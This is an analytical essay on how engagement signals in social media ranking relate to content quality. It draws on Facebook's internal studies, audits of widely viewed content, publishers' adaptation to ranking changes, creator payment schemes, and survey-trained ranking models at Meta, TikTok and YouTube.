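Facebook had data that outsiders lacked, including its own predictions. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts as they get closer to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they later say they don't like them. This applies to any borderline post, such as an insult that falls just short of hate speech, not only to false ones. If engagement depends on closeness to the limit, a stricter rule would remove the worst posts, but the most engaging of the remaining posts would be those just inside the new limit.

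A 2019 internal analysis compared predicted engagement with Facebook's quality score, the Feed Unified Scoring System. According to Cunningham and colleagues, items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality. This is more direct evidence than a count of likes, because the value model adds up predicted engagement.

The next year Facebook surveyed people about whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, were rated "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. These ratings are users' opinions and may have little to do with a post's accuracy, since some people would call a true report of a massacre bad for the world.

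Facebook also tested limiting the "bad" posts. SFist's *Facebook Grapples With How Misinformation and Hate Speech Are Very Profitable* (2020), which summarises a New York Times report, quotes an internal memo that described the results as good except for a fall in sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook. At least in that test, the company had a commercial reason not to limit the posts.

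Many workshop participants had seen the same problem with engagement in general, not just shares, and considered it large but not universal. Cunningham and colleagues do not report the size of these results or of Facebook's, so outsiders cannot compare them with the 7% for news links.

### The most-viewed posts

When journalists published lists of the posts with the most engagement, Facebook (2020) objected that likes and comments don't equate to reach, because its ranking also uses other information, such as survey answers. From 2021 it published its own quarterly lists of the content seen by the most people in the United States, including the top 20 links and top 20 posts.

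Allen (2022), in *The Integrity Institute's Analysis of Facebook's Widely Viewed Content Report*, put these items through four checks. Jeff Allen, the former Facebook data scientist who found Twitter's weights, is a co-founder of the institute. An item failed if it met any of these conditions:

- A typical user could not find the name of a real person responsible for it.
- The account mainly recycled other people's material.
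- A network of pages or groups was spreading nearly identical posts.
- The item or its account broke Facebook's rules.

Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results for 2021 and 2022 as a failure rate of 60–80%, but Allen's own figures for 2021 rose from 65% to 85% during the year.

Part of that rise came from Facebook's choices. It had been boosting posts from health authorities such as UNICEF and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and these posts passed the checks. Late in the year, Instagram Reels replaced those posts on the lists, and many of the Reels came from anonymous accounts. Anonymous items grew from 5% of the lists to 45%. The lists therefore show what Facebook distributed most widely, for whatever reason, and can't isolate the effect of engagement.

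A post can also fail these checks without being false, as when an anonymous page reposts an old joke. Far fewer items involved misinformation than failed the checks. Allen, in *Widely Viewed Content Report Analysis, Q2 2022*, found misinformation in two of the top 20 links (10%) for the second quarter of 2022, and found that seven of all 40 top items (17.5%) broke Facebook's rules. Facebook staff accepted much of this. Stepanov and Agranovich (2022), in *Widely Viewed Content Report, Second Quarter 2022*, wrote that the company had removed five listed items for inauthentic behaviour and one of the top posts for infringing intellectual property.

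The Wall Street Journal reported that the next quarter's lists no longer contained low-quality content by Facebook's internal standard, although the top 100 and top 500 still did. But Allen found in *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3* that most of the top items still failed his checks. He complained that Facebook had not published its standard, whereas Google publishes the guidelines its raters use for search results.

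Counting viewers instead of views changes which sites rank highest. If Facebook shows one site's links once each to 100 people and another's 20 times each to 10 people, the first has ten times as many viewers but half as many views. The Markup's *Facebook Isn't Telling You How Popular Right-Wing Content Is on the Platform* (2021) counted every appearance of a link in the feeds of a panel of users. By this count, sensationalist and highly partisan sites were among the top performers, because Facebook showed them repeatedly to some users.

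Meta still publishes lists of the most viewed content on Facebook in its *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), but the report does not rate the quality of that content. In the second quarter of 2026, the top 20 posts made up about 0.03% of views in the US feed, so even a complete audit of them would reveal little about the feed as a whole. Posts with links to other sites received only 1.1% of views, so studies of news links cover a very small part of what people now see on Facebook.

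### Why politics and health are worse

Many workshop participants said the conflict between quality and engagement was stronger for political and health-related posts. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2016 BuzzFeed analysis, which found that half of the most engaging Facebook posts about that year's US election were misinformation, far above the rate for posts in general.

In Science Feedback's study of 195 accounts in the first half of 2024, Facebook posts by low-credibility accounts got 3.2 times as much engagement per follower as those by credible accounts, and 7.6 times as much when the posts concerned the EU or elections. On these topics, the ratio for views on YouTube also rose, from 1.4 to 2.4, but the ratio on Instagram fell from 2.3 to 1.7.

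Health accounted for about 43% of the misinformation Science Feedback found in October 2025, more than any other subject. The researchers searched for posts on five subjects (health, migration, climate change, national politics and the war in Ukraine) using keywords that included common misinformation phrases, so the 43% partly depends on which subjects and keywords they chose.

Invented stories about health or politics can keep attracting reactions. One plausible reason is that readers can't easily check them. Someone who reads that a vaccine causes infertility, or that a minister took a bribe, has no quick way to test the claim, whereas people soon discover that a football score is made up or a recipe is bad.

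A writer who invents stories can choose the most gripping version, while a reporter has to use what happened. If how gripping the possible versions are follows a bell curve, the most gripping of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Accurate health advice is often familiar or uncertain, while a miracle cure sounds new and certain. In politics, readers also want their side to win. None of the studies here tested these explanations against each other.

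### The selection trap

The relationship between engagement and quality is hard to measure because a platform shows people only some of the available posts. If it picks posts that are high in engagement or high in quality, the two can look negatively correlated even when they are unrelated. For example, four posts might cover every combination of high and low engagement and quality. If the platform leaves out only the post that is low in both, the remaining low-engagement post is high in quality, but only one of the two high-engagement posts is.

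| Post | Engagement | Quality | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping investigation | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Dry council report | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Juicy rumour | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Dull rumour | 0 | 0 | No |

Across all four posts the correlation is zero, since half of the engaging posts are high in quality and so are half of the others. Once the platform drops the dull rumour, the only unengaging post left is high in quality, but just one of the two engaging posts is. Engagement and quality now each average 2/3, and one post in three is high in both, so the correlation is

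r = (1/3 − 2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 × 1/3) = −0.5

If the platform had many posts of each kind and dropped only half of the dull rumours, the correlation would be weaker, at about −0.17.

Facebook's 2020 survey may have this problem, because people normally rate posts that the ranking has already chosen for them. The 2019 analysis could have avoided it, since a platform can predict engagement for a post that nobody has seen. But Cunningham and colleagues don't say which posts the analysis covered. They warn about the problem, but report that workshop participants thought the evidence was often strong enough to show a real negative relationship. A platform could check by having raters score a random sample of posts taken before ranking.

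Some experiments found more untrustworthy content in chronological feeds than in ranked ones, but the ranked feeds also used quality scores, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of engagement signals.

Mosleh and colleagues collected posts regardless of how many people saw them, which largely avoids the effect of the platform choosing what to show. But users also choose what to post. Someone may post a dry Reuters story because she trusts Reuters, but post a story from a site she trusts less only when it is irresistible. Her low-quality links would then get more reactions than her high-quality ones, even if the two sites' articles were equally engaging on average. The 7% describes the links people choose to post, which may differ from everything the sites publish.

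A 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found that false claims spread further than true ones on Twitter, but it used only claims that fact-checkers had examined. Mosleh and colleagues point out that fact-checkers pick true claims because they seem important or controversial, so the true claims they check are not typical of accurate news.

### What source ratings measure

Most large studies of news quality rate the publisher and assume that its articles are about as reliable as it is. This lets researchers score millions of links but hides differences between a site's articles. The score is even less informative for some sites. Rumble and BitChute host other people's videos, MSN republishes articles from many outlets, and Change.org hosts petitions, but each has a single score in the data used by Mosleh and colleagues.

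Rating whole sites instead of individual stories can hide much of the difference in engagement between accurate and inaccurate stories. Suppose 90% of the stories on good sites and 60% of those on bad sites are accurate, and that inaccurate stories get 20% more engagement wherever they appear. If an accurate story averages 100 reactions, stories from good sites average 102 and stories from bad sites 108. The gap between the sites is only about 6%, compared with 20% between inaccurate and accurate stories. A 7% gap between sites could therefore reflect a much larger advantage for inaccurate stories, or no advantage at all if bad sites write livelier headlines for everything they publish.

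Science Feedback avoided this problem by having fact-checkers judge a sample of posts one by one, but this method is much slower. The group annotated 500 posts per platform in each country, out of millions collected. Fact-checkers also sometimes disagree.

The most common objection is that the raters are biased against conservatives. Right-leaning sites do tend to get lower scores, and across the seven platforms the correlation between the average conservatism of shared news and its average quality was −0.93. Mosleh and colleagues reply that groups of ordinary people with equal numbers from each party rate sites very similarly to professional fact-checkers. This is a good answer to the charge that professionals impose their own politics, but a weaker one to the charge that everyone relies on reputation, since both groups might give a low score to a small new site that does careful work.

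This kind of bias matters less for the engagement result than for claims about which political side shares worse news. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rate each site's political lean and checked its ratings against established measures. Among sites with the same lean, lower-quality links still got more engagement, by a slightly larger margin than before.

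## How publishers and organised users exploit the signals

The 7% advantage of low-quality links barely affects any one post. But a publisher that posts fifty times a day may notice it in its monthly figures and change what it writes.

If a platform gives comments more weight in its ranking, posts that start arguments reach more people. Editors see which of their posts did well and write more like them. The number of comments then reflects not only how much readers care but also how hard editors tried to provoke them. Rewarding comments therefore makes them a worse signal, as Goodhart's law predicts.

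### Why experiments on users miss this

When a platform changes its ranking, readers see a different selection from the same available posts the next time they open the app. Publishers take weeks or months to change what they post, and a ranking test on a small group of users gives them little reason to. In a hypothetical example, a calm post and an angry post each get 1,000 views under the old ranking, and the new ranking triples the angry post's views.

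| Who has the new ranking | Views of the calm post | Views of the angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% of users | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3,000 |

The publisher sees a 2% difference during the test and carries on as before. It starts writing angrier posts after the launch, when it sees a threefold difference.

A holdout group doesn't solve the problem, because the publisher's new posts also reach the users who keep the old ranking. Both groups' feeds get angrier, and comparing them misses the increase they share. Cunningham and colleagues note that many publishers say ranking affects them in ways that experiments on individuals don't capture. To measure this, researchers have to compare what publishers produce before and after a ranking change.

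### BuzzFeed and the European parties

The best-known complaints followed Facebook's 2018 redesign, which gave comments and reshares far more points than likes. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive posts were going viral, which encouraged publishers to make more of them. Hagey and Horwitz describe the email in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, based on internal documents they reviewed for the Wall Street Journal.

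Peretti's example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for writing it or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook counted every comment as "significant", the comments alone were worth as much as 480,000 likes. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed struggled to find an audience for its posts about animals and self-care. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

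He had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months. The right-wing site Breitbart lost 46%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the redesign simply rewarded divisive publishers. However, Facebook had reduced the reach of publishers in general, so a publisher's divisive posts may still have lost less reach than its calm ones.

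In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what political parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

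The documents show that the parties said these things and that Facebook's data scientists took them seriously, but they are much weaker evidence that the parties' posts changed as described. The 80% is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party that attacks its opponents has an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite research by Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43%. But the research covered the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, and those clashes alone could explain the rise.

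A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether a Polish party changed its posts in 2018. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that the newspaper's wider series contained "deliberate mischaracterizations".

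Facebook's target for "meaningful social interactions" made the problem harder to fix. In 2020, staff proposed that the company stop ranking posts higher for the reactions they were predicted to get further down a chain of shares, as it had already done for political and health posts. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing this more widely but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. That total included arguments publishers had deliberately provoked, so reducing them would have lowered it.

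### What newspapers changed

Two studies provide better evidence by comparing what newspapers post on Facebook with what they print, since Facebook's ranking should affect the print editions much less. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, examined German newspapers around two Facebook updates in 2013 and 2014 that favoured high-quality news over uninformative posts. They used the print editions to estimate what the papers would otherwise have posted. The papers posted about 30% more news on substantive political issues than this estimate, so publishers also adapt when a platform rewards something worthwhile. The increase was politically balanced, except that the Left Party, which had received little coverage before, gained disproportionately.

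The working paper *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) matched Facebook posts by major American newspapers with the print headlines of the same articles. It scored each headline's slant by whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress used its phrases more. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to reduce political content.

Each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with a gap of about 0.71 points between the print and Facebook versions in the three weeks before the announcement, and 0.41 points in the three weeks after. The gap in emotional tone did not change. Average views per post fell by 27%, but the people who saw a post reacted about as often as before, so a sudden change in readers' tastes is an unlikely explanation.

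Shen's measure of slant is crude. It scores one New York Times headline about a plan to repeal "the Affordable Care Act" as strongly liberal and the print version, about dismantling "the Care Act", as zero, though few readers would notice the difference. The narrower gap also doesn't mean that headlines on Facebook became milder, since articles with strongly slanted print headlines had more slanted headlines on Facebook after the announcement than before, relative to other articles. Editors seem to have rewritten headlines less for Facebook, perhaps because rewriting now did less to help political posts.

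Shen's model of readers, newspapers and the algorithm also implies that about 90% of the extra online slant would disappear if Facebook stopped giving slant more weight than readers do. This estimate relies on many assumptions about what readers and newspapers want and what the algorithm favours. The newspapers' tone did not change, which is some reason to doubt that ranking had been making it angrier, although three weeks is a short time and a political party may respond differently.

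### Asking for reactions

Some producers ask for engagement directly. Silverman and Huang (2017), in *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook*, give the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" They announced that Facebook would demote such posts, using a classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of posts that staff had sorted by type. Pages that repeatedly used the tactic would face stricter demotions after a few weeks, giving publishers time to adapt. Facebook exempted posts that sought help, such as appeals about a missing child or requests for travel tips. It later extended the rule to 22 more languages, to comments, and to speech in videos.

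Facebook announced this policy a month before it raised the reward for comments. A classifier that detects requests for comments would probably miss the BuzzFeed post, which provoked comments without asking for them. If a platform penalises these requests but still rewards comments, some producers will turn to provocation.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), a theoretical paper, gives another reason why such rules may disappoint. In its model, creators can raise engagement by improving their posts or by using tricks. On Twitter, for example, they could earn plain retweets with better posts, or quote tweets with offensive ones. When tricks become harder to use, the average quality of posts in the model can fall. One possible reason is that tricks annoy readers, so a creator who uses them has to offer more quality to keep people reading. Readers could still be better off without the tricks, even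 if average quality is lower.

### Copying what already worked

While working at Facebook, Jeff Allen described an even easier method in an internal presentation, which beSpacific's *Facebook allows stolen content to flourish its researchers warned* quotes. The method was to find an engaged community, collect its popular posts, and repost the most popular ones. Page operators only needed to know whether a post had gone viral before.

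Suppose one original post in 100 becomes a hit, and an old hit has a one in five chance of succeeding again with a new audience. A page that only copies hits would then have 20 times as many hits per post as one that writes its own. The reactions to the copied posts don't show whether the page is a good source, even though they are real and readers may enjoy the posts.

People in Kosovo and Macedonia used this method on a large scale. In 2019, Allen found that they ran about 15,000 pages with mostly American audiences, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2021). The pages reached 140 million US users a month, including 75% who had never followed any of the pages but saw the posts through Facebook's recommendations. Salon's *Facebook allowed trolls to reach 140 million Americans a month* (2021) adds that the operators ran Facebook's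 largest Christian American page.

Most of these pages seem to have been run for money. *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (Hao, 2021) describes how Facebook's Instant Articles programme put advertisements in publishers' articles and shared the revenue with them. At one point, as many as 60% of the web domains in the programme used the spammy writing tactics of clickbait farms. In Myanmar, a successful operator could earn thousands of dollars a month, ten times the average salary.

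Legitimate media ran six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement in Myanmar in 2015. Facebook opened Instant Articles to publishers worldwide in 2016, and by 2018 legitimate media ran none of the top ten. The timing suggests that payments through the program contributed to the shift, but much else changed in Myanmar during those years. Meta disputed Hao's core findings.

Facebook also objected that the Kosovo and Macedonia pages belonged to "financially motivated spammers" and were not political influence operations. That distinction matters less to readers when political content is profitable. Former employees of Twinmark Media, a Philippine company that had covered celebrities, told researchers they promoted Rodrigo Duterte before the 2016 election because experiments showed that posts in his favour did well.

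### Organised likes, reports and blocks

Users can exploit the signals by coordinating how they respond to posts. Friends who agree to like each other's posts can create the appearance of early interest. By Mick's reading of X's code, early interest helped decide which new post got a reserved place in the feed. Users can also attack a post or account by reporting or blocking it together. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Burrell, Kahn and others, which found that Twitter users used such controls to benefit themselves, their accounts or a cause.

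The damage from false reports depends on how the platform uses reports. If it adds them up, a large enough group can push a post down for everyone. If it predicts each user's chance of reporting a post, as X does, false reports change the score through the training data and should mostly affect the feeds of people who resemble the group. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts its human reviewers check first, so false reports can waste reviewers' time and delay more urgent cases.

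Some platforms cap the number of reports that count, or adjust for how often each person reports. Others have explored trust scores for users. Suppose 10 ordinary users and an organised group of 500 report a harmless post, while 100 ordinary users report one that breaks the rules. The platform gives ordinary users a trust score of 0.6, because moderators upheld 60% of their past reports, and gives members of the group a score of 0.05.

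| How the platform counts reports | Harmless post | Rule-breaking post |
|---|---|---|
| Every report counts as 1 | 510 | 100 |
| At most 50 reports count | 50 | 50 |
| Each report counts by the user's trust score | 31 | 60 |

The cap removes the group's advantage, but the platform still cannot tell the two posts apart. Trust scores rank them correctly, but only because the platform already knows the group's record. New accounts have no record, and a group could build a good one by reporting obvious spam for a few weeks. A platform can also use the scores to decide whether to demote a post immediately or send it to a reviewer. Cunningham and colleagues give no figures on how well any of these defences work.

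### Paying creators for attention

X pays creators according to how many times its paying subscribers see their posts (Social Media Today, *X boosts incentives for original content creators*). Provoking those subscribers can therefore earn money as well as attention. *One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Robby Lefkowitz, who has made $80,000 this way, usually earning between $3,000 and $10,000 a month. He said he stands by about 80% of his posts and means the rest to be more provocative. His case doesn't show how many people make a living from outrage.

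TikTok provides better evidence that creators respond to payment rules. In May 2023, it began a programme in the United States and other countries that paid only for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compares random samples of 10,000 videos from before and after the change. The number of long videos rose from 39 to 103, too large an increase to be due to chance, although the study had no comparison group to rule out other causes. The proportion of videos about conspiracy theories stayed about the same, so the payments did not noticeably push creators towards that subject.

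X has changed its payments repeatedly in 2026. In April, it cut payments to accounts that mostly repost other people's material to 60% of their previous level and announced a permanent deduction for users who put "BREAKING" on every post. In May, its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that several large accounts had been automatically reuploading videos from smaller ones. Kumari (2026), in *X cracks down on repost accounts, shifts payouts to original creators*, reports that X will now credit most of the views to the original creator.

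In July, X began using Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from the payment programme, according to *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026). *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026) reported that a separate reward scheme for original content was due in September.

When Bier announced the April deductions, he promised that X would not limit anyone's reach. The penalties might therefore deter someone who posts for the money, but someone who provokes arguments for a political cause loses nothing. Under Meta's 2025 rules, by contrast, accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's content on Facebook can lose distribution as well as payments, according to Verdict's *X’s monetisation overhaul will hit aggregators and clickbait hard* (2026).

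### Machine-made posts and automated accounts

Generative AI makes it easier to find out what draws reactions. If the appeal of different versions of a post follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, roughly twice as far as the best of ten. A language model can write 1,000 versions of a story about a rescued dog in an afternoon, more than most writers would produce. The producer can then post many of them and copy whichever gets the most reactions.

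There are few reliable figures on how much of a feed consists of such posts. *The Dead Internet Theory* (2025), a survey of research on artificial interactions, describes content farms that produce large volumes of repetitive material to game the algorithms, but it doesn't measure how common they are. YouTube has barred payment for mass-produced, repetitive videos since July 2025, which suggests that it considers them a problem.

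Automated accounts can also supply the reactions. If they like and reply to machine-made posts, the platform may end up promoting posts that no person has enjoyed. X's payment rule offers some protection because only views by paying subscribers count, so every fake viewer needs a subscription. The rule protects only the payments, though, so likes from free automated accounts could still help a post reach real people.

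### Advice from the code

X's decision to publish its code also helps people who want to game its ranking. Within days of the January 2026 release, PiunikaWeb published advice for creators based on users' readings of the code. It recommended asking questions, leaving "hooks" for replies and being "slightly contrarian". The site also calculated that a reply is worth about 150 likes if the post's author then engages with it.

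That figure is based on weights that match Twitter's 2023 file, not the ones X published in August. PiunikaWeb also repeated a claim that bookmarks are "huge multipliers", but they turned out to have no weight. Creators who followed this advice were adapting to a formula that X had already replaced.

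## Surveys, negative feedback and quality scores

A publisher can provoke replies by insulting somebody, but it is harder to make readers say afterwards that the post was worth their time. Platforms therefore supplement predicted reactions with survey answers, with dislikes and similar complaints, and with quality scores. Each enters the value model as another weighted term:

score = Σ (weight × P(reaction)) + a × P(good survey answer) + b × P(dislike) + c × quality score

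The weight b is negative, and so is c when its score measures something bad, such as clickbait. The table adds these terms to our two example posts' scores under X's August 2026 weights. We invented the new predictions and weights.

| Term | Weight | News link | Friend's photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted reactions | as before | 0.195 | 0.152 |
| She would say it was worth her time (50% and 80%) | 0.1 | +0.050 | +0.080 |
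| She would dislike it (0.2% and 0.05%) | −20 | −0.040 | −0.010 |
| It is clickbait (30% and 0%) | −0.1 | −0.030 | 0 |
| Total | | 0.175 | 0.222 |

The link still scores slightly higher with the survey term (0.245 to 0.232), but it loses its lead once the system counts likely dislikes. The system can do this even if our user has never answered a survey or disliked a post, because it predicts both from her own history and other people's behaviour.

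### Asking a few people and predicting for everyone

Every day, Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen Facebook Reels sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports thousands of answers a day. There are far fewer answers than likes, but Meta can choose whom to ask.

People still choose whether to answer, which can skew the results. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok corrects for this. A second model predicts each user's chance of answering, and each answer is weighted by 1 divided by that chance. Suppose TikTok surveys 500 keen users, of whom 20% answer, and 500 reluctant ones, of whom 4% answer. If 80% of the keen users and 40% of the reluctant ones like the video, the true figure is 60%. If those who answer are typical of their group,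 the unweighted answers give about 73%, because 100 of the 120 come from keen users. Weighting each keen user's answer by 5 and each reluctant user's by 25 gives 60%.

| Group | Answers | "I like it" | Weight per answer | Weighted answers | Weighted "I like it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 100 | 80 | 5 | 500 | 400 |
| Reluctant | 20 | 8 | 25 | 500 | 200 |
| Both | 120 | 88 (73%) | | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

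The correction recovers the right figure here, but 20 people now represent 500, so a few careless answers would change the result a lot. The correction also assumes that reluctant users who answer have the same tastes as those who don't.

The platform then trains a model to predict how each user would answer about each video. Meta reduces the five-point answers to yes or no and trains a small model whose inputs include the predictions its main ranking model already makes. The small model learns which mix of predicted reactions goes with a good answer, which partly replaces the judgement engineers used to rely on. However, a model that relies on behaviour will have trouble detecting regret that doesn't affect what the user does.

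TikTok asks people whether they liked a video and, in a separate survey, whether it was suitable for the platform and, if not, why. According to the formula given by Yu and colleagues, TikTok multiplies each predicted survey answer by its weight, then adds the results to the scores for likes, follows and so on to get the final score.

### What survey-trained ranking has achieved

In 2020 Facebook began ranking political content based partly on how it predicted users would answer a survey question about whether a post was "worth your time". Views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, according to an internal document cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The question doesn't mention accuracy, but false political posts may tend to disappoint people for other reasons, such as headlines that exaggerate the story. The fall could also reflect fewer views of political posts overall, which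 can't be ruled out from the summary.

Meta's old rule for guessing people's interests on Reels was correct for 48.3% of the videos it picked as good matches. The survey-trained model is correct for 63.2%, so more than a third of its picks are still wrong. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Those gains are the least surprising, since Meta had trained the model on the same question. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved, but doesn't say by how much or how long the test ran.

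Meta adds that the new ranking shows people more niche videos and fewer that are merely popular. Besbes and colleagues' model would predict a shift in this direction, because engagement counts barely reflect how much a few people love something.

On TikTok, launching the survey model reduced reports by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. Two components that TikTok added to a basic version of the model raised long-term retention by 0.01%, which is a very small effect even on a platform of that size.

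### How much an answer tells the platform

Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using predicted survey answers. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. If a platform chose the 10% of posts with the highest predicted answers, and both predicted and actual answers followed bell curves, the actual answers for those posts would average only about a third of a standard deviation above the mean.

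Some of that weakness comes from the survey answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that people may tick boxes at random, which no model can predict. The predictions may therefore follow people's actual opinions more closely than 0.2 suggests, though by an unknown amount. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model may predict answers well for content about cats but badly for content about politics.

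The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make other people angry. Several also said it is hard to get anything except a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Most posts meet the low standard of being "worth your time".

A ranking depends only on differences between posts' scores, so the survey term is nearly useless when posts get similar answers. If our user would approve of the photo 92% of the time and the link 90% of the time, a survey weight of 0.1 separates their scores by 0.002, too little to change their order. YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering mostly superlatives, with options running from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

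*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, directly compared three survey questions. The researchers collected about 199,000 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. They tested whether a person's answer about one video helped predict whether they would return the next day, when the prediction already used their activity over the previous 28 days and much other data. "Low-signal" users are those with little history.

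| Question added to the prediction | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, low-signal users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| How likely are you to return to view more posts like this? | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. This doesn't contradict Meta's claim that ranking by interest match improved retention. A ranking model applies the same preference to every video a person sees, even though one answer about one video may barely predict whether the person returns the next day.

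Bakhshi and colleagues put the return question into Meta's ranking cautiously. A video gets a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and loses points in proportion to the shortfall if it is below 0.38. Anything in between keeps its score. They set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the videos below it would deserve the penalty, which means that about 40% would not. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. (The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only a percentage makes sense for a count of sessions.)

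The survey question that best predicts whether users return may be a worse measure of value to them. A guest who can't stop eating potato chips could truthfully say she is likely to come back for more while wishing that somebody would take the bowl away. If asked whether the chips were "worth your time", she could at least say no. Bakhshi and colleagues claim only that their question predicts short-term return, and they say this does not establish longer-run value for users.

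### YouTube's satisfaction models

YouTube says it measures "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they consider valuable, by asking viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. An Arab News report described an update that used a large ongoing survey to promote videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently. Mozilla, which campaigns on YouTube's recommendations, disputes the company's account and argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. YouTube hasn't published how much weight it gives each signal, so outsiders can't settle the dispute.

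*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer YouTube system that treats every signal, including the survey answer, as an unreliable measurement of the same hidden preference. The system was built for Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos, where watch time is particularly hard to interpret. A viewer who watches 12 seconds of a 15-second clip has finished 80% of it, and one who watches 60 seconds of a three-minute video has finished a third, so ranking by seconds favours the long video and ranking by completion favours the short one.

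The model first predicts each reaction from factors unrelated to whether the video suits the viewer, mainly the video's length, the viewer's general habits and the current session. A second part of the model then has to explain the difference between the predicted and actual reactions. For example, if people typically watch 13 seconds of a 15-second clip and 40 seconds of a three-minute video, a viewer who watches more than 40 seconds of the long video shows more interest than expected, and one who watches just under 13 seconds of the clip shows slightly less than expected.

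The second part uses three numbers to describe what is left: how much the person consumes, how actively she responds, and whether her response is favourable. Likes, dislikes and survey answers anchor the third. When YouTube ranks videos, it uses the first and third numbers and drops the second, on the grounds that a tendency to respond is not evidence of preference unless one knows whether the response is favourable. By that reasoning, a prediction that someone will reply should add nothing to a post's score if it doesn't include whether the reply will be favourable, but X gives such a prediction ten times the weight of a like.

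In a 14-day test, the new model raised YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" by 2.67% without worsening the other measures YouTube was tracking. Chang and colleagues don't define the metric. The result is good evidence that viewers were happier if the metric comes from surveys, but much weaker evidence if it comes from behaviour.

### Predicting dislikes

A 2022 Facebook analysis, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Facebook nevertheless trained a model on light forms of negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used the predicted chance of a dislike to rank posts.

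| Measure | Change against the control group |
|---|---|
| "Worth your time" | +3.3% |
| "Helps to understand political issues" | +3.9% |
| "Leads to useful political discussions" | +4.3% |
| Viral inflammatory content | −8 to −10% |

Facebook trained the model on clicks and found the improvement in surveys, so two different ways of asking people gave consistent results. This is more persuasive than a rise in the answers a model was trained to predict. The published summary omits how long the test ran and what happened to activity.

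A dislike can also mean simple disagreement. If conservatives dismiss liberal posts and liberals dismiss conservative ones, ranking by predicted dislikes will show both groups less of the other side, much as ranking by stated preference did in the Twitter audit. Facebook got around this by adding up negative reactions to each account and looking for accounts that many different kinds of people disliked. Using this to identify low-quality content changed answers to the question "is this high quality" by more than 2%.

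### Controls that few people use

Most platforms at the workshop said that, apart from following accounts, only a few percent of users ever use the controls that let them tell the platform what they want in their feeds. Twitter research from 2022 put the proportion of users who opted out of the algorithmic feed at between 1% and 10%.

Many people don't know what feedback controls are available. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American adults who use YouTube, and 44% had never heard of the "Not interested" button. Among those who had, 82.8% used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or a little under half of everyone surveyed. They rated its effectiveness at 3.42 out of 5. Platforms may see such low figures in their own data because people who have used the button don't necessarily use it regularly.

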